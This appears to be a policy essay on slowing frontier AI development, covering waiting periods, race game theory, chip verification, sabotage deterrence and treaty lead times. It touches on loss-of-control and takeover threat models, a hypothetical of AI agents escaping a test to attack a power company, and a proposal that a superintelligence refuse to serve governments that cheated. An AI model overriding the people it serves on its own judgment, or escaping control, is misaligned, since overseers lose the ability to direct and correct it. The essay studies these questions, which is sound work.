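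Carlsmith's argument for restraint in *AI for AI safety* (2025) depends on when the restraint happens. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to help greatly with safety but not yet able to overpower people. AI can speed up research on both capabilities and safety, and he wants the safety research to outpace the capabilities research or restrain it. Time gained in the sweet spot is more useful than time gained earlier. Amodei has a similar reason for thinking a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

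The 14-day wait fits this argument well because Anthropic may use a new model immediately for safety and security work. For two weeks, its safety researchers have a better tool than its capability researchers.

Companies could also waste the time. If a company postpones a training run but continues to improve its algorithms, the next model may make a larger jump in ability. That is why Lifland estimates the six-week delay gains only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The time would also be wasted if evaluators found a problem and nobody had the authority to act on it.

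Slowing down has drawbacks even when people use the time well. Amodei argues against stopping altogether because he believes that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's computing power for AI. He estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. Such a company could give up part of that advantage and still keep pace. Security also matters to his argument, because a lead is of little use if a rival can steal the model.

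### Can't companies slow down without new rules?

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, says companies are free to slow down without new rules. Anthropic's delays show he is partly right. But the company chose to wait 14 days, while its chief executive, Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone. The most likely reason is competition. According to Parekh, Amodei considers even six weeks a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that applied to all of them would let each wait longer without falling behind the others.

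Häggström agrees with Sacks that Anthropic could slow down on its own, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks a company that might destroy the world has a duty to delay that outcome whatever its competitors do.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the essay. Amodei has since moved closer to Karpf's position, warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

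Until a law passes, though, Anthropic decides how long it waits and can change its mind. The company went public in November, so its shareholders also have an interest in that decision. The delays did not obviously hurt its share price, which was up about 8% on the day of the announcement, though possibly for other reasons.

### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Chamath Palihapitiya complains that Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. His complaint applies to some of the plan's principles more than others. A waiting period affects the leading companies most and gives the rest time to catch up. Smaller companies would be exempt until they got close to the frontier.

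The capability thresholds are more likely to protect the leaders. A newcomer that reached one would need expensive monitoring and security before it could go further, and the leaders already have teams for that work. An open-source developer would have even more difficulty, because it cannot recall a model or keep others from removing its safeguards. That may be a good reason to restrict the most dangerous open models, but doing so would also remove a source of competition. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Regulators could reduce the leaders' advantage by publishing the safety standards and paying for small developers' tests.

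### Is pacing too weak?

Advocates of a halt think Amodei's plan is far too modest. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants to stop the car. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after reading the second essay he changed the figure to 85.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed because China was determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing the race. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead. Larsen and Dean likewise think the year gained by their cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that year to put a more durable agreement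 in place.

Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

How much slowing is enough depends mainly on how long the safety research will take. If it takes a year or two, a strict cap on computing power might gain most of that time, but a 60-day wait would not. If it takes decades, as MIRI's researchers think it could, neither measure would gain nearly enough time. Nobody has a reliable estimate, which is a good reason to choose a form of pacing that governments can tighten quickly. An audited cap allows this, because an agency could lower it from 15% to 5% without designing a new system.

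## Would rival states comply, and could anyone check?

If the United States slows its own AI companies, it gains time only until a rival catches up. The usual objection is that China would carry on. Whether China would carry on depends on what each government expects to happen if it wins the race, and on whether either could tell if the other was cheating.

### When racing is the best choice

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) imagines two companies or countries, A and B, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other, but it does expected damage *r* to both. If *r* is 0.75 and the damage from two projects adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

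| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.75 |
| **A holds back** | −0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

A does 0.25 better by racing than by holding back, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each ends up with −0.5, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to hold back would be worthless unless something left the cheater worse off.

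Other values of *r* give different games. It also matters whether a second project adds to the danger. If recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which, then two projects are no more dangerous than one.

| Expected damage from one project | If the damage adds up | If both projects share one danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both race and both gain | Both race and both gain |
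| 0.75 | Both race and both lose | Both race and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither races | Either both race or neither does |

In the bottom right case, a player whose rival holds back should hold back too, because it would lose 0.5 by racing. But if the rival is already racing, the danger exists anyway, and a player that holds back only gives up the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but each might as well light one if the other does. He thinks people would end up in this situation mainly out of habit, because AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead.

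He expects the truth to fall between the two columns. If a second project adds half as much danger as the first, the same arithmetic gives a prisoner's dilemma when *r* is between 0.67 and 1. When *r* is between 1 and 2, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. When *r* is above 2, each player holds back whatever the other does.

"China will race anyway" can mean two things. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race even if it were sure that the US had stopped, so a treaty would need penalties. In a game with two stable outcomes, China would race only because it expected the US to, and good evidence of American restraint might be enough to persuade it to stop.

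Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the second game is the right model. They say states have a strategic reason to race only if superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and in that case the risks of war and loss of control are also highest. In their example, a state gives itself a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence and a 10% chance of a failure that threatens human survival. A government that put the chance of such a failure at 0.1% could accept all their reasoning and still race.

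### How much fear would be enough?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad a loss of control would have to look before two self-interested states stopped racing. They express its cost, *C*, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses is safe but slower. If the rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

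*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *P* − 1

*W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all). *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both states behave alike. *B* measures how much racing helps, and equals 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A similar formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced:

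*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W*/0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *P* − 1

The table applies both formulas to four cases. The first three have evenly matched states, and the uncertainty is 0.1 except in the third.

| Case | Both pausing is stable from *C* = | Nothing else is stable from *C* = |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
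| Winner takes all, one state has an 88% chance of winning | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Two states that see catastrophe as three times as bad as winning is good could keep to a pause, but they could just as easily stay stuck in a race. If they saw catastrophe as more than 8.9 times as bad, they would no longer need to trust each other to keep to a pause. Sharing the benefits of AI would make a pause easier to sustain because it would reduce the winner's advantage.

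When one state has a clear lead, it is more willing to pause than its rival. In the last row, the leader pauses once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the other state keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6, because its best chance to catch up is while the leader is being cautious. For both to pause, the country that is behind, which in AI is usually China, has to be more frightened than the leader.

Human extinction would presumably be far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so a government that accepted the 15% figure ought to pause. But many governments would not accept it. If a government thought racing helped just as much but carried only a 1% risk, the 1.6 in the first row would become 38. The model also leaves out what each government believes about the other's fears, which affects the result.

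Roussel and colleagues say that a longer game, more countries or domestic elections could also change the outcome. A state that "pauses" in their model can still win, so the model describes slow, careful development better than a halt. Two of the paper's seven authors, one of them Aguirre, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition.

They also argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. Most of this evidence concerns the public and researchers in Western countries. It reveals little about what Chinese leaders believe, and Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly in September is evidence against the argument.

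### What could inspectors see?

Verification matters most when both outcomes are stable, because a state then has reason to stop if it has evidence that its rival has stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to track AI chips. One combines a register of owners and locations with physical inspections, and the other builds monitoring into the chips.

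| Method | What it can establish | How intrusive it is | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip production and sales | How many chips exist and who bought them | Moderate; manufacturers open their books | Partly, through export licences; there is no international register |
| Data-centre power use | That a large site exists and is busy | Low; much of it is visible from outside | The technique does, but no AI agreement uses it |
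| Inspections | Whether the chips on site match the register and, with access to the machines, what they are doing | High | Not for AI, though arms control has long used them |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | Where a chip is and whether it is training a model or running one | Few visits, but monitoring inside the owner's hardware | Not in a secure form |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and forbidden research | High for the people involved | Partly; some laws protect whistleblowers, but no scheme covers both countries |

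New chips are the easiest to count because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to count because they have to be found first. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, would look for them using company reports, supply-chain records and both countries' intelligence services.

Power use can reveal the largest sites. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, roughly as much as 58,000 American homes. The treaty would require monitoring starting at 16 chips, which need about 11 kilowatts, as much as nine homes and too little to stand out. Power data also cannot show whether a company is training a new model or serving customers.

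Inspectors need access to the machines to tell whether a state is complying. Occasional visits could miss a banned training run, because the largest sites could finish one in hours. Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuous physical access at first. They admit this could leak sensitive information, and a government that uses the same data centres for military work would have a good reason to refuse.

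Monitoring built into the chips could reduce the number of inspections and let owners use their chips for more purposes. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure versions were at least two years away. Until they exist, the main obstacle to tracking chips is political, because governments would have to let inspectors in.

Counting chips does not reveal better algorithms, so inspectors would also need interviews and whistleblowers. Both are harder to rely on where reporting a state project could lead to prison. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI show that companies can give outsiders close access, but those companies chose their evaluators. Neither the US nor China has let the other's inspectors into a frontier laboratory.

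### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments that neither trust nor inspect each other might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. They argue that a state that builds superintelligence could overpower all others if it keeps control of the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control, so other states have a reason to stop the project either way.

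Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would watch one another's AI projects through espionage and respond in stages, from covert interference and cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres. The threat would make racing less attractive, because a country could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project and lose it to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already roughly in this position, since AI projects are easy to disrupt. They argue that governments should acknowledge the stand-off and make it more stable.

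One objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. A nuclear test is a single event that other countries can detect, but AI improves gradually, and a company that automates its own research may look much the same from outside as it did the month before. Under the strategy, states would tell each other in advance what they would not tolerate and how they would respond. Conitzer similarly says that starting recursive self-improvement could become a distinct decision if people defined a clear red line. But even with Anthropic's own risk report, outsiders could say only that the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, and a foreign spy would probably know less.

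Uncertainty about the trigger leads to false alarms. Suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in one year out of 20. Intelligence services detect 90% of real bids but raise the alarm in 10% of years without one. They would then raise a correct alarm in 4.5% of years and a false one in 9.5%. About two alarms out of three would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

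Escalation is the most serious danger. The US and China both have nuclear weapons, and the victim of a cyberattack might not know whether it was a limited warning or the start of a war. Defenders of MAIM reply that early responses can be small, and that countries can build data centres far from cities so even a physical attack would kill few people. Like MIRI, they would rather have clear rules than leave a frightened government to improvise, but preferring clear rules doesn't show the threats would stay limited.

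Sabotage may also only delay a project, since a rival can rebuild. The strategy could still work, because delay can be useful and the threat is meant to make attacks unnecessary. A bigger problem is that deterrence works best against a country that tries to get far ahead. If the US and China advanced side by side, neither would be making an obvious bid for dominance, and both could reach systems they could not control at about the same time. The more developed form of MAIM tries to prevent this with inspections and jointly controlled off-switches, but these require most of the cooperation that an arms-control treaty would.

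### Punishing those who cheat

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), David Manheim proposes a different penalty. He argues that states and companies should publicly agree to punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement, with a penalty larger than what the violator gained. This statement would back up whatever rules the parties had agreed elsewhere and contain no AI rules of its own.

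The penalty for cheating has to exceed the gain because cheats are not always caught. If cheating is worth *G* and the chance of detection is *p*, the penalty must be more than *G*/*p* to make cheating a loss on average. With a 50% chance of detection, it has to be more than twice the gain. It is hard to think of a sanction large enough to deter a state that might win permanent dominance, and after the state had won, there might be nobody able to impose it.

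Manheim suggests, unusually, that the superintelligence itself could enforce the agreement. If it shared human values well enough to understand treachery, and had learned of the agreement from its training data, it could refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it. A government planning a secret project would have to worry that it would gain nothing even if it succeeded. This approach needs no inspectors and fewer signatories than a treaty.

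Whether Manheim's proposal would deter a government from cheating depends on what that government expects to build. If it were confident of making an obedient superintelligence, it would expect the system to take orders, not judge it. Manheim replies that a system that ignored promises and widely shared norms would be untrustworthy, and so disastrous for its creators too. That is plausible, but a reckless government would disagree. The proposal also asks states to let an AI system judge them, which will not appeal to people whose main aim is to keep humans in control. Manheim claims only that it would shift incentives "at least marginally", and it may be worth trying for that, since it would take very little to do.

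### Where the United States and China stand

In the months before the September summit, American officials described the race in winner-takes-all terms. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In Roussel and colleagues' model, this belief corresponds to a *W* close to 1, which makes restraint hardest.

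The two governments have nevertheless begun to cooperate. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

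The hotline lets each side promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert. The hotline does not provide verification, because each side learns only what the other notices and decides to disclose. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took weeks or months to notice some of their own incidents.

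If AI agents escaped from a test in California and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake this for an American attack and retaliate. A credible call within the hour would make that less likely. Such a call would be useful under a treaty, and even more so if the two countries were relying on threats of sabotage.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more specific agreement that no major military operation should begin without human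 involvement. That restricts the use of AI in war but not the development of more capable models.

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the summit, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both sides used the same tests, each could at least interpret the other's results, which would be a modest start on verification without inspectors.

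China presents itself as the more willing partner. Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. The plan makes the UN the main forum and calls for shared safety standards, risk assessment and more help for developing countries. China would give up little under these proposals and gain influence over the rules, though it may still be sincere. The proposals mostly concern sharing technology and setting standards, and do not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories.

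Export controls are the main point of conflict. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. Bessent says China has ordered few because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind.

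Amodei wants to keep the controls while seeking agreement with China on safety, and he welcomed the hotline. His position makes sense for the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model, since a country with a secure lead can slow down without losing it. But the same lead gives the country behind a reason to keep racing while its rival is cautious. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and the more it makes, the more any register of chips will depend on records that only Beijing can disclose.

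Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could make the hotline more useful by agreeing there on which incidents each side must report and how quickly.

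## Can rules be in place before they are needed?

If Trump and Xi agree in Miami on which AI incidents to report, officials will still have to write the procedures and staff the hotline. That work is part of the measure's lead time, which runs from when it is proposed to when it is in force and working. Arms-control treaties have usually had lead times of more than ten years, while companies and a government can sign a voluntary accord within weeks. Whether a measure arrives in time also depends on how much time is left before the point of no return.

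### How long have rules taken?

The table splits the lead times of six sets of rules into four stages. The figures are differences between calendar years, so each could be off by up to a year.

| Rules | Years before talks on a text | Agreeing the text | Bringing it into force | Making it work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 7 (1958–65) | 3 (to 1968) | 2 (to 1970) | 1 (to 1971) | 13 |
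| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 (1968–80) | 12 (to 1992) | 5 (to 1997) | 26 (to 2023) | 55 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 8 (1974–82) | 5 (to 1987) | 2 (to 1989) | 7 (to 1996) | 22 |
| START, between the US and the Soviet Union | Under 1 (1982) | 9 (to 1991) | 3 (to 1994) | 7 (to 2001) | 19 |
| EU AI Act | 1 (2020–21) | 3 (to 2024) | Under 1 | 2 (to 2026) | 6 |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 13 (2013–26) | At least 2 more | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

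Deciding where to start and stop the count takes some judgment. For the nuclear treaty, it starts with an Irish proposal at the UN in 1958, and for the ozone layer, with two chemists' warning about CFCs in 1974. The count stops when the rules first served their main purpose. Nuclear inspectors had a standard agreement in 1971, the US destroyed the last declared chemical weapons in 2023, and rich countries had to stop making CFCs by 1996. Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

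Writing a treaty's text is often not the slowest part. Governments took three years to agree on the nuclear treaty after Washington and Moscow had both proposed drafts. They negotiated the Montreal Protocol in nine months, but only after spending several years on a more general convention. Talks between only two parties can also be slow. If Anyone Builds It notes that START took nine years of intermittent talks.

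How long a rule takes to work depends on what it requires. Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention started within weeks of its entry into force, but destroying the weapons took another 26 years. A ban on new training runs could take effect quickly, as the inspections did. Removing dangerous models already in circulation would be slow, like destroying the weapons, and harder, because nobody would know where all the copies were.

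Five of the six rows are also successes, which makes the table too optimistic. Governments spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the US rejected the draft. Failed talks have no lead time to put in the table, but anyone estimating the chances of a new treaty should count them.

The talks on autonomous weapons may or may not produce binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but the proposal failed. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Activists mostly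 blame Russia and the United States, which want fewer limits on developing such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", which may be fair given that the talks have gone on for 13 years.

Governments can agree on a treaty faster if they leave out the countries that object. Canada called for a ban on anti-personnel mines in October 1996. Governments adopted the text eleven months later, and it came into force in March 1999. The US, Russia and China never joined. A mine ban can protect many people without them, but a ban on superintelligence without the US and China would not cover most frontier developers.

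### What made the White House Accord so fast?

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence 17 days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Either interval is far shorter than any in the table.

The accord was quick because it avoided most of the stages. It fits on one page, as Basu points out, and it needed the consent of one government and six companies. No parliament had to ratify it, and there were no penalties to negotiate. The final stage, in which an auditor checks a company's controls, has been slower. The companies have set no date for their auditors to finish, so the accord's lead time, which includes this stage, is still unknown.

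Agreements between the US and China also show a gap between signing and implementation. In September, the White House said the two countries' new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November, it was still unclear who would answer the hotline. A week after the Shenzhen summit, neither side had explained how its promise to keep humans involved in major military operations would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

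Governments can act fastest under laws that already exist. The US Commerce Department needed no new statute to put export controls on Anthropic's models in June, so it could act within days.

### A test for being in time

Let *T* be the time from now to the point of no return and *L* the lead time of a measure. The measure is in time if *T* is longer than *L*, so its chance of being in time is

P(*T* > *L*)

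Legg's forecast allowed a simple version of this calculation for Minimal AGI. Planning against a loss of control requires the same kind of forecast for the point of no return, but most published windows end with other events, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the point of no return comes within one year, a 50% chance that it comes within three years and an 80% chance that it comes within ten, with the probability rising in a straight line between those dates. The remaining 20% covers later dates and the possibility that it never comes. A measure that takes one year to put in place then has a 90% chance of being in time, and one that takes three years has a 50% chance.

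The probability that the point of no return has already come rises from 50% at year three to 80% at year ten. If it rises evenly, it reaches 50 + 30 × 4/7, or about 67%, by year seven. A measure that takes seven years therefore has about a 33% chance of being in time.

Suppose an immediate slowdown adds two years to *T*. The seven-year measure is in time if *T* would otherwise have been more than five years, and the chance of that is about 41%.

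| Lead time | Start now | Start a year late | Start now, with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 3 years | 50% | 46% | 90% |
| 7 years | 33% | 29% | 41% |

The slowdown helps the three-year measure most, because the invented forecast puts the greatest danger between years one and three. With two extra years, that measure is in place before the greatest danger, while the seven-year measure still arrives long after it. Under the same forecast, a late start hurts the one-year measure most, lowering it by 20 points.

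Governments would also need time to arrange a slowdown. If that took two years, the slowdown could help only if the point of no return had not come by then, and the three-year measure's chance of being in place in time would be 70% instead of 90%. Assuming that a slowdown adds two years is also generous, since most published estimates for waiting periods on new models are below six months. Adding six months would raise the three-year measure's chance from 50% to 60% and the seven-year measure's from 33% to 35%.

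Lead times are also uncertain. A planner who thinks a treaty is equally likely to take three years or seven should average the two results, which gives about 41%. The calculation is harder if *T* and *L* are correlated. A frightening incident may be a sign that *T* is short, but it may also make politicians act faster, as the attack on Hugging Face probably did. In that case, treating *T* and *L* as independent would underestimate the chance that the measure is in time.

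A measure has to work as well as arrive in time. Suppose a voluntary scheme takes one year to set up and has a 90% chance of being ready in time, while a treaty takes seven years and has a 33% chance. If ready in time, the scheme would prevent a loss of control in 10% of cases and the treaty in two thirds. Overall, the scheme would succeed in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1) and the treaty in 22% (0.33 × 0.67). A low chance of being in time is therefore a better reason to start a strong measure now, and put something quicker in place meanwhile, than to give up on it.

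### The cost of acting too early

The test above favors starting as soon as possible because it assumes lawmakers already know what to write. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why they often don't. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

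The EU AI Act shows that rules written early can leave out important systems. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add those rules while negotiating the rest of the law. If they had finished it in 2022, it would have lacked those rules, and amending it might have taken years.

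A rule can also do harm by banning something useful, or by giving people false confidence that somebody has dealt with the danger. Officials then have to spend time defending or fixing the rule. A treaty would be especially hard to fix if every member had to agree to the changes.

The invented forecast shows how much governments would have to learn for waiting to make sense. Suppose a law that takes three years to put in place is started today, with a 50% chance of being in time and a 50% chance of addressing the right problem. Its chance of doing both is 25% (0.5 × 0.5). Waiting a year lowers its chance of being in time to 46%, so its chance of addressing the right problem would have to rise to about 55% to compensate. For a law that takes one year, that chance would have to rise to 64%.

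People who disagree about when to act could argue about those percentages. Amodei's change of position in 2026 suggests that people can learn a lot in a year, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect to learn little by waiting. The calculation also assumes that a badly aimed law is worthless and permanent, but there are several ways to make such a law easier to correct.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

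A government can pass a rule now that takes effect only if AI crosses a threshold, as the conditional treaty would. The slow work of drafting and ratifying is then finished before the rule is needed, and the rule does little harm if AI never crosses the threshold.

Someone has to keep the threshold up to date. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler would revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Few legislatures can work that fast, so the EU left revisions to an agency, as did a California bill that the governor vetoed.

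Governments also have to agree on what would count as proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by a researcher named Righetti to start from evidence that would persuade politicians and the public to intervene, and then design tests to produce it. One of his examples is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with an AI system's help. If governments accepted such a test in advance, they would have less to argue about once the results came in. His approach puts the burden of proof on governments, whereas Miotti and a co-author want developers to provide evidence of safety.

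The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let the head of its agency immediately change the limits on training compute, the size at which a cluster is covered and the boundaries of forbidden research, if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then vote. This would cut the lead time for a new limit to days, but only once the treaty was in force. It would also give one official a great deal of power for a month.

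### Measures that expire

Temporary measures limit the damage from a mistake because they expire unless somebody makes the case for keeping them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

In July 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments in combining genes from different organisms, to allow time to learn about the new technology. Seven months later they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety conditions. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as the work turned out to be safer than many had feared. The case is encouraging, but the biologists had less money at stake than AI companies do and were not racing to build something that might dominate the world.

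Temporary measures can also end too soon. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections, and the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. An AI pause with an expiry date would give companies a reason to prepare for the day it ended, and a single government could end the pause by refusing to renew it. Legislators could reduce both problems by making the end depend on a safety condition as well as a date, but then they would have to define the condition.

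### Preparing in advance

Governments can also shorten a measure's lead time before they decide whether to use it. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the nuclear treaty came into force, so an existing agency could carry out the treaty's inspections. An AI treaty would have to create its own agency, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no existing agency either, but its members set one up and trained inspectors in the four years between signing and entry into force.

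The treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere shows how quickly a well-prepared negotiation can end. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban since 1958, and they agreed the text in ten days in Moscow in July 1963. The treaty was in force by October. They were also quick because they left underground tests legal, which let them avoid the hardest question, inspections. A treaty on superintelligence could not easily avoid inspections, because a training run gives off nothing like the fallout that exposes a bomb test.

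For AI, preparation could mean registering chips, training evaluators, testing monitoring equipment and drafting emergency laws. In the invented example, work that cut a treaty's lead time from seven years to three would raise the chance of it being ready in time from 33% to 50%. This is twice the gain from the two-year slowdown, and doing both would raise the chance to 90%.

Preparing rules in advance costs little compared with halting AI, and much of the work would be useful even if the danger were decades away. But preparation only removes delays that money and technical work can fix. The talks on autonomous weapons, for example, took 13 years for reasons other than a lack of draft texts.

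### The red lines that were due in 2026

In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what nobody may use it for. That deadline is close. More than 300 prominent people have signed the call, including Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. More than 90 organisations support it, including the Millennium Project.

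The campaign asked for the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" within about fifteen months. The more detailed steps on its website are less ambitious. They end in late 2026 with either a UN General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement by ministers that launches them. In the table of past cases, it took between five and 43 years to get from that stage to a working agreement.

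The campaign endorses no particular red lines, but it gives examples. Governments had made uneven progress on them by early December 2026.

| Example of a red line | What governments have agreed |
|---|---|
| AI must not decide to launch nuclear weapons | The US and China agreed on this in 2024 |
| No killing by weapons without meaningful human control | Two more years of talks on a possible accord |
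| No AI that copies or greatly improves itself without permission | Nothing between governments |
| No AI that people cannot shut down at once | Developers who signed the Paris declaration promised shutdown mechanisms, without penalties |

The stronger demand will almost certainly not be met, because no agreement of that kind is close and 26 days remain. Very little time is left to meet the weaker one, too. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). The Call for Control was published later that month, and by the next day 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). But it asked UN members only to explore creating an institution.

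The nearest thing to an invitation to negotiate came on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. António Guterres asked UN members to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI's risks, with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants them to develop it within a year, which would be by November 2027, almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Governments wrote the mine ban that quickly, but without the great powers. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of December, wants the AI framework to be globally inclusive, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

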